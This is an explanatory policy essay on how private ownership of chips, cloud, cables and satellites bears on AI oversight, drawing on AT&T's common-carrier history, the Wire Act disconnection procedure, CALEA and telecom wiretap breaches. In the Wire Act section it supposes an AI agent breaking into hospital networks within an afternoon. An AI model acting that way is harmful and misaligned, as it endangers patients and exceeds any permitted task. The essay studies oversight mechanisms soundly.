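# Private control of satellite, telecom and cloud chokepoints, and what it means for AI oversight

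## Background: chokepoints, their owners and AI oversight

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on physical equipment, most of it owned by a small number of companies that design and make the chips, run the data centres, finance the undersea cables and launch the satellites. A company that supplies something an AI developer or an army cannot do without can also withhold it. In 2026, Ukrainian officials said that SpaceX had disabled the satellite internet access that Russian drones relied on, as Lunić (2026) recounts in *Who Holds the Switch?*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis. A government that can direct such a supplier has a practical way to enforce rules on AI, while one that can only hope for its help depends on a firm that may fail, refuse, or give in to pressure from someone else.

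### Why market share is only half the story

A chokepoint is a facility or service that many users need, few suppliers offer, and nobody can replace quickly, such as a street's water main or the only road bridge to an island. A large market share alone does not make something a chokepoint. If a bakery that sells nine-tenths of a town's bread closes on Monday, the supermarkets can bring in bread from elsewhere by Tuesday. If the bridge closes, the islanders are stranded until someone starts a ferry, even if it carried only one per cent of the region's traffic. Market share shows roughly how many people a closure would affect. The harm to each of them depends largely on substitution time, which is how long a user needs to get an equivalent service working.

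The effect of a cutoff also depends on the reserves of whoever is cut off. A hospital with two days of generator fuel can keep running through a one-day power cut, but a five-day cut leaves it without power for three days. AI developers have a large reserve of chips, since those already installed keep working if a chip designer stops selling to them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) put the median time between a leading AI chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years (a frontier model is one of the most capable of its day). A chip embargo therefore takes effect over years. Developers have almost no reserve if the owner of a rented data centre suspends their account. The suspension takes effect the same afternoon, leaving them with only the computing they have already arranged with another provider.

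A chokepoint becomes a lever when someone uses it to make others obey a rule or demand. The supplier can refuse service outright, sometimes by serving only the devices on an approved list, called a whitelist. It can also limit service, monitor it, or attach conditions to it. A know-your-customer rule, which requires a supplier to verify who a customer is before or while serving them, is a form of monitoring. A part whose loss stops everything that depends on it is called a single point of failure, and it can be lost by accident, without anyone deciding to cut off service. A flood can close an island's only bridge as completely as a hostile gatekeeper can.

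Lunić sets a stricter test for what the commentary calls "switch power". The infrastructure must be central to an operation, no comparable substitute can exist or be deployable in time, and the provider must have real discretion over access, price, coverage or conditions of use. The discretion requirement is a useful addition because a company that merely carries out fixed instructions may own a chokepoint, but whoever gives the instructions holds the power.

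### Who owns the chips, data centres, cables and satellites

A request to a chatbot travels from the user's device over local networks, and often over an undersea cable or a satellite link, to a data centre where specialised chips compute the reply. These layers differ in how concentrated their ownership is and how long they would take to replace.

Control is most concentrated in chips. By late 2025 the American designer Nvidia accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, by Epoch AI's estimate. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives Nvidia more than 80% of the narrower market for AI graphics processors, which excludes the custom chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Nvidia does not manufacture its own designs. Taiwan Semiconductor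 Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, for Nvidia and most of its rivals. TSMC in turn relies on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory that goes into each chip. A customer who switches from Nvidia to AMD can therefore still depend on TSMC. Alternatives cannot be built quickly, because data centres can take years to build and connect, and chip plants even longer (Jackson and Hogg, 2025).

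Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, has a few more owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone held around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that came from chips it designed. This makes Google less dependent on Nvidia than the others are. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the compute they use. In early 2026 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller firm CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch counts rented chips as belonging to their owner, which is the right method for a question about control because the owner can switch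 them off. The estimates omit chips smuggled into China, which may amount to about a third of that country's compute.

A cloud provider rents out computing power over a network. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the world market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas 2026). Their combined share of 61% was almost the same as a year earlier, even though total spending had grown by 55%, to $168 billion a quarter. These shares cover all cloud infrastructure, not only AI. Switching providers is harder than the number of alternatives suggests. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* summarises a January 2025 study in which US Federal Trade Commission staff warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it contractually and technically harder to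 switch. The staff added that these partnerships give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that nobody else has.

Ownership of undersea cables has changed dramatically. Until about a decade ago, groups of regulated telephone companies owned most of the cable bandwidth and leased it out much like a utility, according to Staple's *The coming fight over big tech's subsea cables*. Staple also says these cables carry over 99% of internet traffic, a figure that fits traffic between continents best, since much domestic traffic stays on land. The big technology companies used less than 10% of international cable capacity before 2012 and 69% by 2021, according to Jackson and Hogg. TeleGeography's *Connecting the AI Revolution* gives a figure of 75% for 2025, for a somewhat wider group that includes AI companies and newer cloud firms. Mauldin (2026), in *A (Refreshed) List of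 Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings*, lists more than 60 cables in which such companies have a stake, up from 20 in 2017, and names Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as investors. Heavy use by a few firms is still a weaker kind of concentration than TSMC's, because traffic from a broken cable on a busy ocean crossing can move to another one, although this isn't possible for a country with a single cable.

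Satellites carry little of the world's traffic, but they reach ships, front lines and places where the ground network is down. The dominant service is Starlink, SpaceX's commercial satellite internet. SpaceX also offers a version for governments and militaries, called Starshield. By late 2025 Starlink made up roughly two-thirds of all working satellites, though that share is a poor measure of how many customers could switch to another provider. Lunić describes a monopoly with competition coming from Amazon's Leo network and the EU-funded IRIS², and judges that dependence has grown faster than anyone can build alternatives.

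Some of these owners operate in several layers. SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI in 2026, which put it in Synergy's cloud ranking with 3% of the market. It also owns the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Google designs chips, rents out compute, invests in cables and trains its own models. A developer that rents compute from such a company depends on a competitor.

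### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence*, published by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman in the journal *International Security* in 2019, is the standard account of how states exploit positions like these. Farrell and Newman observed that real networks grow lopsided because newcomers connect to the points that already have the most connections, until most traffic runs through a few hubs. Earlier writers had often expected global networks to spread power around, because everyone in a network depends on everyone else. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can observe every cell. It can also shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

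Their main financial example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records and used them to trace terrorist financing. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, under European sanctions law and the threat of American penalties. In this account, a state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub's owner orders, and states differ widely in these powers.

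In AI, the theory applies first to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China. But the production chain also runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, so the US government needs other governments' cooperation, or leverage over their companies, to block access to it.

Farrell and Newman also expected chokepoints to lose their power with use, because states that have been harmed by them, or fear they will be, try to leave the network or build around the hub. Chips are a fair example of how far such efforts get. After US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, the Chinese company developed its AI chips through a separate manufacturing chain, and they made up roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Jackson and Hogg cite an estimate that Huawei's share within China was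 much higher, at 28%, against 54% for Nvidia. Yet Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Repeated use of a chokepoint does produce substitutes, but they can remain much smaller than what they replace for some years.

The theory is mainly about states. It treats the company at the hub largely as something a government can compel, which fits SWIFT better than SpaceX. A firm with discretion can act on its own account, and a government with no authority over the hub can still put pressure on the firm. Lunić writes that Chinese authorities froze plans to expand the Shanghai factory of Tesla, which Elon Musk runs alongside SpaceX, and cited data security concerns tied to Starlink's rollout over Ukraine.

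Firms and states also have two powers short of cutting off a service. The first is to slow it by reducing bandwidth, delaying deliveries or putting a customer at the back of the queue for new chips. The customer often cannot tell a deliberate slowdown from ordinary congestion, and cannot appeal a decision that nobody has announced. The second is to attach conditions, such as a ban on certain uses, a higher price or a demand for information. During US operations against Iran, SpaceX reportedly raised its prices for military satellite services, and the Pentagon paid because it could not realistically replace them mid-campaign.

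### Three kinds of AI oversight

AI oversight is the ability of regulators, developers or commanders to see what an AI system does and to correct or stop it. These groups need different things from networks and compute, and a control that helps one group may hurt another.

Public regulation of developers works through laws, inspections, records and penalties. A regulator needs to know who is training or running powerful models, and where. The core argument for governing AI through compute is that large training runs need large stocks of chips, which somebody has sold and somebody houses. Several governments already impose requirements on models trained with more than a stated amount of computation. A regulator rarely needs a live connection to the system it regulates, so if a cable breaks for a day, it can carry out the inspection the day after.

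A developer's monitoring of its own models is a continuous operation, and an interruption of even an hour can matter. The developer needs a steady flow of records showing what users ask and what the model does, computing power for the software that scans those records, and enough control over the servers to block a user or withdraw a model. When the developer rents its servers, the model and the monitoring software may run on the same cloud provider, which is then a single point of failure for both. The monitoring also covers only copies the developer can reach, so it misses any model that someone has downloaded or stolen and runs elsewhere.

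Among forms of AI oversight, human control of AI-enabled weapons tolerates the least delay or disruption in communications. An operator who is supposed to approve or call off an attack needs to see what the weapon has found and send it an order, possibly within seconds and while an enemy is trying to jam the link. More onboard computing power lets a drone operate longer without the link, but it doesn't keep the operator informed.

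A system's response to a lost link depends on how engineers built it. A system fails closed if it stops when it loses its supervisor or its connection, as a train does when the driver lets go of the dead man's handle. It fails open if it carries on, like an office firewall set to let all traffic through after a crash. Neither design is safe for every system. A chatbot that stops delays its users, but a hospital's diagnostic system that stops may harm a patient, and a drone that stops in flight will fall on whatever is below it.

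A chokepoint's usefulness for oversight also depends on whether an AI system is designed to stop or keep running when it loses its connection. If it stops, or "fails closed", whoever controls the connection can shut the system down. If it "fails open", cutting the connection removes the supervision but leaves the system running. Ordering a satellite company to cut service could therefore ground one drone and leave another operating unsupervised.

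### Questions for every case

Ownership figures alone cannot settle whether a given chokepoint helps or endangers oversight. The answer turns on particulars:

- Who can act? It may be the company, the government where the company has its headquarters, the government where the equipment stands, or an intruder who has broken in.
- On what authority? A contract, a statute and an executive's personal judgement can all end in the same loss of service. Some laws restrain the supplier. A common carrier, for example, is a transport or communications firm that must by law serve all customers on reasonable, non-discriminatory terms, and competition law sometimes lets rivals demand access to an essential facility, an input that they need and cannot duplicate. Other laws give the state a direct line to one firm, as with the is-informed letter, by which the US Commerce Department tells a single company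 that a specified export needs a licence.
- How fast does the action bite? Users of a rented server or a satellite link feel it immediately. Buyers of chips may not feel it for a year.
- What notice do users get, and to whom can they appeal? Notice gives a hospital or a military unit time to prepare, but it also gives a smuggler time to move. An appeal that takes months is worth little to someone who needed the service last night.
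- How soon can users switch? A second supplier named in a contract counts only if it can take over the work in time, with equipment already installed and people who know how to use it.

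## The telephone monopoly and the duty to serve everyone

For most of the twentieth century, Americans made most of their calls over a network owned by one company, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T). AT&T and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, owned most local exchanges, the long-distance lines between them and the factories that made the telephones. Apart from one year around the end of the First World War, the federal government left this chokepoint in private hands and set conditions on how AT&T could use it. The most important condition was that AT&T had to serve everybody, and such a duty makes it harder to use a chokepoint against dangerous customers.

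### What the government required of AT&T

Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president for the second time in 1907, wanted a single national telephone system led by his company. AT&T bought independent telephone companies, took control of the telegraph company Western Union, and refused to connect many independents to its long-distance lines. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust case, AT&T settled with the government in a letter from its vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury. In this Kingsbury Commitment, the company agreed to sell its controlling stake in Western Union, stop buying competitors, and let independents that did not compete with it use its long-distance network. It did not have to connect its local exchanges to a rival's, so in a city with two telephone companies, a shop that wanted to reach everyone still needed two telephones.

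In August 1918 the government took over the telephone and telegraph networks as a war measure, and President Wilson put Postmaster General Albert Burleson in charge. Vail's managers kept running the system day to day because nobody else knew how. Burleson raised long-distance rates, and the Supreme Court ruled that the states could not stop him. The companies got their networks back a year later. In 1921 Congress went further in AT&T's favour with the Willis Graham Act, which treated the telephone as a natural monopoly, a business that one firm can run more cheaply than several. AT&T could again buy competitors if the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railway regulator, approved.

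The Communications Act of 1934 wrote the duty to serve into federal law and created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to enforce it. Congress copied much of the design from the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which banned discriminatory pricing by railways (Ramzanali, *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2025). Section 201 requires a common carrier to provide interstate service to anyone who reasonably requests it. Section 202 forbids unreasonable discrimination in prices, facilities or service. A customer whom a carrier turns away can complain to the FCC or sue for damages in federal court, but not both. Federal courts can also hear cases from people who can't get service because a carrier violated the Act, under another provision of the U.S. Code, *Compelling furnishing of facilities; mandamus; jurisdiction*.

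Section 706 of the same Act lets the president order carriers to put defence traffic first in wartime. To close radio stations or hand them to a government department, the president needs only to proclaim a national emergency or public disaster. Congress added similar powers over wire networks in 1942, but the president must proclaim a war or a threat of war to use them, and they lapse no later than six months after it ends. Owners are entitled to compensation, and an owner who thinks the president's figure is too low can take 75% of it and sue for the rest. The section has no provision for warning customers.

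A satellite link is radio, so Starlink's equipment in the United States plausibly falls under the looser emergency test. It is much less clear that a data centre is a facility for wire communication, since it mainly does computing. Section 706 would be a poor tool for AI oversight anyway, because a president could use it to shut down a network without anyone having to establish which user is dangerous.

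The next disputes were about what customers could attach to the network. The Hush-A-Phone was a small cup that clipped onto a telephone's mouthpiece to keep conversations private. AT&T's tariff, the terms of service it filed with the FCC, banned any attachment the company had not supplied, and the FCC sided with AT&T. A federal appeals court overruled the FCC in 1956, holding that subscribers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The FCC struck down the ban in the 1968 Carterfone case, which concerned a device that linked two-way radios to telephone lines. AT&T had argued that it needed control over attachments to protect the network. The FCC eventually replaced that control with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet, so AT&T, which sold competing devices, no longer judged which devices were safe to connect.

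The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. Under a settlement that took effect at the start of 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms, and kept its long-distance service and manufacturing. The regional firms had to give every long-distance company the same quality of connection that AT&T received. MCI, a rival of AT&T, had already won an antitrust case over this issue. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 then opened the local networks to competitors. It required every carrier to interconnect with other carriers and to let customers keep their telephone numbers when they switched. The established local companies also had to lease parts of their networks to newcomers, though the Supreme Court later refused, in *Trinko*, to let customers enforce that duty through antitrust law.

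Over seventy years, the government moved from limiting what AT&T could buy to specifying whom it had to connect, at what quality and with whose equipment. Each step reduced the company's discretion and therefore its ability to use the network as leverage.

### Why these duties do not cover broadband

The 1996 Act also distinguished between telecommunications and information services, a distinction the present law still relies on. A "telecommunications service" carries a user's information from one point to another without changing it, while an "information service" offers the ability to store, process or retrieve information. Of the two, only a telecommunications service makes its provider a common carrier.

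For almost twenty years the FCC put internet access in the second category, then in 2015 moved it to the first so it could impose net neutrality, a ban on blocking or slowing lawful traffic. It reversed itself in 2018 and again in 2024. Courts upheld both the 2015 and the 2018 decisions because a doctrine called *Chevron* required them to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in June 2024.

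On 2 January 2025, in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), three judges on the federal Sixth Circuit appeals court read the statute for themselves and set aside the FCC's 2024 order. The FCC had treated broadband companies as a "dumb pipe" that moves data. The judges held that these companies offer customers the ability to acquire, store and use information, which makes broadband an information service. The Free State Foundation's *Court Sets Aside FCC's New Title II Order* (2025) called this a straightforward reading of the Act. In *Sixth Circuit Ruling on FCC Authority Threatens Consumer Protections and Open Internet*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge called the ruling a major setback for consumers and competition. The full court refused to rehear the case in March 2025, and in August the public interest groups gave up on an appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's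 *In re: MCP No. 185* (2025). State net neutrality laws remain in force, as Broadband Breakfast noted in *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*.

The ruling concerned internet access, but the definitions also matter for cloud computing. Renting out storage and processing is close to the textbook case of an information service. If companies that mostly move data are not common carriers, the FCC almost certainly could not classify Amazon's or Microsoft's clouds as common carriers under the existing Act. Imposing a duty to serve on cloud providers would need a new statute.

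### Serving everyone and refusing someone

A carrier that must serve everyone cannot refuse customers it considers dangerous. If AT&T could have done so, the duty to serve would have meant little, because a company can usually find something dangerous about a competitor or critic it wants to be rid of. Overseeing AI through cloud companies depends on this power to refuse, so a government that wants them to turn away reckless AI developers is asking for something the 1934 Act was written to prevent.

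The conflict has never been total, because customers have long had a right to service only for lawful use. American courts took that view of telegraph and telephone companies as early as 1883. In its tariff, Illinois Bell, AT&T's subsidiary in Chicago, forbade customers to use its lines for gambling and promised anyone it disconnected a hearing before the state utility commission. But a use can be dangerous without being unlawful. A carrier could drop a bookmaker because bookmaking was a crime, whereas a developer that trains a powerful model carelessly may be breaking no law, and a common carrier would then have to keep serving it.

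Someone also has to decide whether the use is unlawful. By the 1940s, telephone companies in several states were disconnecting customers on the word of the police, and courts disagreed about whether the companies needed to see evidence first. Congress settled that question for gambling in 1961.

### How the Wire Act disconnects a customer

The Wire Act, *18 U.S.C. § 1084* (2011), makes it a crime for a betting business to take bets over interstate wires. Subsection (d) sets out what telephone companies must do about customers who use their lines for illegal gambling. The U.S. Code still had the same wording in July 2026.

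The first court test involved Telephone News System, a small Chicago company with 70 lines and one telephone number. Anyone who called it heard recorded horse-racing results, free of charge, and an advertiser paid the company $600 a week. The judge set out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Telephone News System, Inc. v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.* (1962), and they show how each step works:

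1. **Written notice.** A federal, state or local law enforcement agency, acting within its jurisdiction, writes to the carrier that a customer is using or will use its line to send or receive gambling information illegally. On 25 April 1962 a senior Justice Department official sent Illinois Bell such a letter. It was a few sentences long and cited only "information in the files".
2. **Notice to the subscriber.** The carrier must give the customer reasonable warning. The official suggested five days. Illinois Bell wrote to Telephone News System on 27 April and gave it eight, without explaining what it had done wrong.
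3. **Disconnection.** The carrier must then cut the service. It has no discretion. Illinois Bell set the time for 9 a.m. on 5 May.
4. **Immunity.** Nobody can win damages from a carrier for complying with the notice, even if the agency was mistaken.
5. **Access to a court.** Anyone affected can ask a court or a state agency to keep the service on or restore it. Telephone News System sued on 4 May, a day before the deadline, and the judge ordered Illinois Bell to leave the lines alone while the case ran.

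In court, the government, which had joined the case on Illinois Bell's side, had the burden of proof. It had to show only that illegal use was more likely than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial. Its main evidence was testimony, taken after the lawsuit began, from a Michigan bookmaker who had called the number about six days a week. The judge found no breach of the federal Wire Act, although the original letter had alleged a federal crime. He did find a breach of an Illinois gambling law, which was enough to establish illegal use.

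A three-judge panel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois upheld the procedure in *Telephone News System, Inc. v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.* (1963). Judge Julius Hoffman's opinion treated disconnection as a way to prevent future gambling, so the safeguards of a criminal trial did not apply. A customer who acted promptly could get a hearing before losing service, and Hoffman thought that was enough for due process.

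Judge Hubert Will, who had made the findings of fact in 1962, agreed reluctantly. An Illinois criminal court could have fined the company at most $500 for a first offence. Losing its telephones would put it out of business, which he called "the death penalty", and the government could make that happen by sending a short letter and meeting a civil standard of proof. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in a single sentence in *Telephone News System, Inc. v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.* (1964).

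Will's worry seems well founded. The government is generally immune from damages claims too, so a customer who loses service because of a mistaken letter, and fails to get a court order in time, has nobody to sue. The carrier's own immunity also skews its choice toward complying, since it owes no damages for obeying a bad letter but breaks the law if it ignores a valid one.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *AT&T Corporation v. Coeur d'Alene Tribe* (2002) shows the consequences. The Idaho tribe had federal approval for a lottery that people in other states could enter by telephone. Several state attorneys general sent AT&T letters under section 1084(d), and AT&T refused to provide a toll-free number, although the judges thought it would probably have welcomed the revenue. More than thirty states, most of which ran their own lotteries, supported the refusal in court. The Ninth Circuit held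 that the states had acted outside their jurisdiction in sending the letters. The ruling came six years after federal regulators approved the lottery's management contract.

### Could the same procedure cut off dangerous computing?

The idea most worth copying is to have one body decide on a refusal of service and another carry it out. If Google or Microsoft could disconnect an AI developer whenever it judged the developer unsafe, it could also disconnect a competitor. Under a procedure like 1084(d), the provider would act on a public agency's notice, and the developer could challenge that agency in court. Hoffman's opinion defended this division partly on the ground that police are better than telephone companies at finding illegal use. With computing, the provider may well be better at it. A detective could call the Chicago number and listen to the racing results, but nobody outside a data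 centre can readily tell a dangerous training run from a weather forecast. An agency would need reports from cloud companies before it could write a sensible notice.

It would also need a law to enforce. Section 1084(d) creates no offence of its own and relies on gambling laws that already define what people may not transmit. Hacking is already a crime, so a notice against a customer who uses rented servers for AI-driven break-ins would have a similar legal basis, but a notice against a developer whose model might help someone make a weapon would have none until a legislature passed the necessary law.

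Minnesota stretched the existing text in 2009, when its officials cited the Wire Act in telling 11 telephone and internet companies to block 200 gambling sites. The lawyer John Morris said in *Novel effort in Minnesota seeks ISP gambling block* (Svensson, 2009) that a court was unlikely to compel internet providers because they were not common carriers. The site owners were also not the providers' subscribers, so the providers had nobody to notify. A trade group sued, and the state withdrew its notices within weeks, according to *Minnesota drops effort to block online gambling* (MPR News, 2009). Since the Sixth Circuit's ruling, the common-carrier obstacle applies to broadband too, and it applies with more force to cloud computing. A legislature could remove it fairly easily. Wisconsin's version of the procedure, as published by FindLaw, already covers any public utility under the state's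 utility commission.

Timing is harder to fix. Ten days passed between the government's letter and the planned disconnection in Chicago, and the court order then kept the racing line open for at least fifteen months more. That delay did little harm because the line only carried racing results, but an AI agent that is breaking into hospital networks can finish in an afternoon. Notice also gives a developer time to copy its model to another provider. Telephone News System did not have that option because Illinois Bell was the only telephone company in the area. So an order to one cloud company may achieve little unless it binds the others too.

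An emergency version would probably have to suspend service first and hold the hearing afterward, within a day or two. Hoffman's opinion cited some precedent for this, a 1950 Supreme Court decision that let officials seize misbranded drugs before any hearing, even where the seizure might ruin a business. But the faster service is cut off, the more harm a mistake does, and a blanket immunity like the one in 1084(d) would leave the customer to bear the loss. It would be fairer for the government to compensate a developer that wins its hearing, as it must compensate the owner of a network it seizes under section 706.

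Closing a cloud account can also harm far more bystanders than disconnecting a bookmaker's telephone. The bookmaker's callers can do without his service, but a cloud account may run a model on which thousands of businesses rely. Section 1084(d) lets "any person affected" go to court, which would include those businesses, but only the subscriber gets a warning. A computing law should extend that warning to the developer's customers when the danger allows. It should also limit who can send notices. Fifty attorneys general, some with a local industry to protect, are the wrong people to judge AI models, and one agency with technical staff would be less likely to repeat the lottery case.

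### Proposals to regulate the cloud like a utility

Several American scholars and think tanks want Congress to place duties like AT&T's on cloud providers. Ramzanali's proposal is unusually concrete because it includes a draft bill. The bill would forbid cloud companies to discriminate between similarly situated customers in access, price or quality of service, including by favouring their own subsidiaries and the firms they invest in. It would also ban volume discounts and free credits for new customers. Providers would have to let customers move their data out at no charge and connect their systems to other clouds. Within a year, cloud companies would have to give up any business that makes AI models or applications for sale, much as Congress once separated railways from coal mines.

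The main argument for these rules is that cloud companies have a conflict of interest when they rent computing to their own competitors. By Ramzanali's figures, the cloud market is also about as concentrated as American fixed broadband, where the three largest firms hold 68%. Separation would particularly help AI oversight, because a cloud company with no AI models of its own would have less reason to misuse a safety rule against an AI developer and would have no laboratory of its own whose breaches it might overlook.

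The draft does not resolve the conflict between serving all and refusing some. It would require providers to check the identity of certain foreign customers and to publish their policies on denying service. But it has no equivalent of section 1084(d), so a provider that suspected a customer of something dangerous would have to decide for itself whether a refusal counted as discrimination. If it guessed wrong, injured customers could sue for three times their losses. Ramzanali's explanation of the neutrality rule limits it to "lawful and reasonable use", but the draft's nondiscrimination clause omits those words. The draft would also delete a proposed duty to report the training of large AI models, which critics had called unworkable and out of proportion to any proven risk. That would be a loss for AI oversight, because an agency could hardly send notices about training runs it didn't know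 about.

The most immediate objection to such rules is cost. A customer who commits to spending a fixed sum gives the provider a reason to start building a data centre. Banning discounts for such commitments would make that investment riskier and would probably raise prices for the largest AI developers. Start-ups would lose the free credits that many of them start with. Forced separation could also leave outside developers with less computing. The bill exempts computing that a company keeps for its own use, so Google could comply by closing its rental business and keeping its chips for its own models. Ramzanali replies that break-ups can benefit shareholders, partly because some customers avoid buying from a competitor. This may be true of Amazon, whose retail and cloud businesses have little to do with each other, but it is less convincing for Google, whose cloud business and AI models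 share the same chips.

The older complaint that utility regulation raises costs is weaker against the draft bill, which sets no prices and guarantees no returns. Economists showed in the 1960s that a firm tends to buy too much equipment when its regulator guarantees a return on its capital.

AT&T's history supports both sides of the argument about innovation. Critics can point out that the makers of the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that attached to a telephone, fought from 1948 to 1956 for permission to sell it. The Sixth Circuit's opinion opens with Congress's statement that the internet flourished with a minimum of regulation. But AT&T banned the cup, and the regulator's failing was to allow the ban. After *Carterfone*, independent firms sold answering machines, fax machines and modems to people who didn't need AT&T's consent, and home internet access began over those modems. Rules that force a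 monopolist to admit outsiders have a better record than rules that protect its plans. Much of the draft is of the first kind, but its ban on discounts and credits is not, and might well stop new cloud companies from winning customers from the big three.

AT&T's history lends most support to the objection of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The Willis Graham Act let AT&T resume buying competitors with the approval of a regulator, which allowed nearly every purchase, and thirty years later the FCC defended AT&T's monopoly on attachments. A cloud regulator would face the same pressure. It would depend on three companies for most of its technical information, and possibly for its own computing, since every major federal agency already uses the government's programme for authorising cloud services. The draft sets no minimum size for the firms it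 covers, so a small provider would have to meet the same rules as Amazon with far fewer lawyers. Ramzanali tries to limit the risk of capture by writing the main prohibitions into the statute and letting states and injured customers enforce them in court, so that a captured agency could not waive them.

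## Wiretap access in telephone networks and the Salt Typhoon break-in

An agency that sends notices about dangerous cloud customers needs a way to find out what those customers are doing. For telephone networks, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 provides one. It requires American carriers to build their networks so that the government, with legal authority, can listen to a particular customer's calls. Such equipment is just as useful to a spy, and intruders have reached it in Greece and the United States.

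### What CALEA requires of carriers

Tapping an old telephone took little more than a second pair of wires on the customer's line. Digital switches, mobile phones and call forwarding made this harder, and by the early 1990s the FBI feared that it would obtain valid court orders that carriers could not carry out. Congress responded by making interception a design requirement. As the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) summarises the Act, a carrier must be able to:

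- intercept one subscriber's communications;
- give the government call-identifying information, such as the numbers dialled, if it is reasonably available;
- deliver both to the government;
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other people's communications and information about the surveillance itself.

Agencies cannot dictate how a carrier designs its equipment, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard complies automatically. Carriers pay for compliance on equipment installed since the start of 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2009).

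To listen to calls in a criminal case, investigators must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to suspect a serious crime. An order for call-identifying information alone is much easier to get. The agency serves the order on the carrier. A carrier employee checks it and enters the target's number into the system that controls interception. The Act requires an employee to take part so that the police cannot switch on a tap by themselves. The network then copies each call and sends the copy to the agency over a separate connection, while the original call goes through as usual.

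The target of a wiretap gets no warning, so they cannot challenge it in advance. In a criminal case, the judge must normally ensure that the target is notified within 90 days after the tap ends. Until then, the safeguards are the judge and the carrier's employee, and an intruder who directly controls the equipment bypasses both.

CALEA exempts information services, the category that includes internet access. But the Act's own, wider definition of a carrier includes services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) used that definition to extend the wiretapping duty to broadband companies that own their networks and to internet calling services that connect with ordinary telephones. A federal appeals court upheld the extension in June 2006, and the companies had until 14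 May 2007 to comply, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *VoIP and Broadband Internet Access Providers Face Approaching Compliance Deadlines Under CALEA* (2007). Broadband companies today must therefore be able to wiretap any customer, even though they have no common-carrier duty to serve everyone.

The Act does not cover cloud computing or most messaging apps. Providers of these services must hand over stored data when they receive a warrant, but they do not have to build systems for live interception. A telephone company also does not have to decrypt a message if it does not hold the key.

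### The Greek Vodafone affair

On 10 March 2005 the Greek prime minister learned that someone was bugging his mobile phone. More than 100 people were targeted in all, including the mayor of Athens and an employee of the American embassy (Schneier, *Story of the Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, 2007). All were customers of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile company. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, IEEE Spectrum, 2007), the main technical account, also lists the defence and foreign ministers, senior military and police officials, activists and journalists.

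The intruders had planted software in four switches that the Swedish firm Ericsson had supplied to Vodafone. A 2003 upgrade had added Ericsson's interception functions to the switches. The intruders' software operated these functions directly and sent copies of the calls to a set of prepaid mobile phones. Vodafone had not bought the separate program for entering lawful wiretap orders, which would also have recorded every tap, so its staff had no record of the taps to check.

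The taps ran from the summer of 2004 until March 2005. They came to light because the intruders updated their software in January 2005 and accidentally blocked some text messages, which led Ericsson to investigate. Vodafone's chief executive then had the software removed, and later said the company had to act at once. The removal alerted the eavesdroppers before the police could trace the phones receiving the calls. Records that might have identified the eavesdroppers were already gone or soon disappeared. Vodafone's head of network planning, Costas Tsalikidis, was found hanged the day before the prime minister heard of the taps.

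The culprit was still unknown when Blaze (2007) discussed the case in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal*. Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former American embassy official in 2015, but no court has established who was responsible.

### What Salt Typhoon reached

News broke in September 2024 that a Chinese state-backed group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into several American telephone and internet companies. The count later rose to at least nine, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). A former FCC official told the Senate Commerce Committee that the group had also entered at least 200 other American organisations. The group took millions of call records, as well as calls and texts of selected people, including Donald Trump, JD Vance and Kamala Harris during the 2024 presidential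 campaign.

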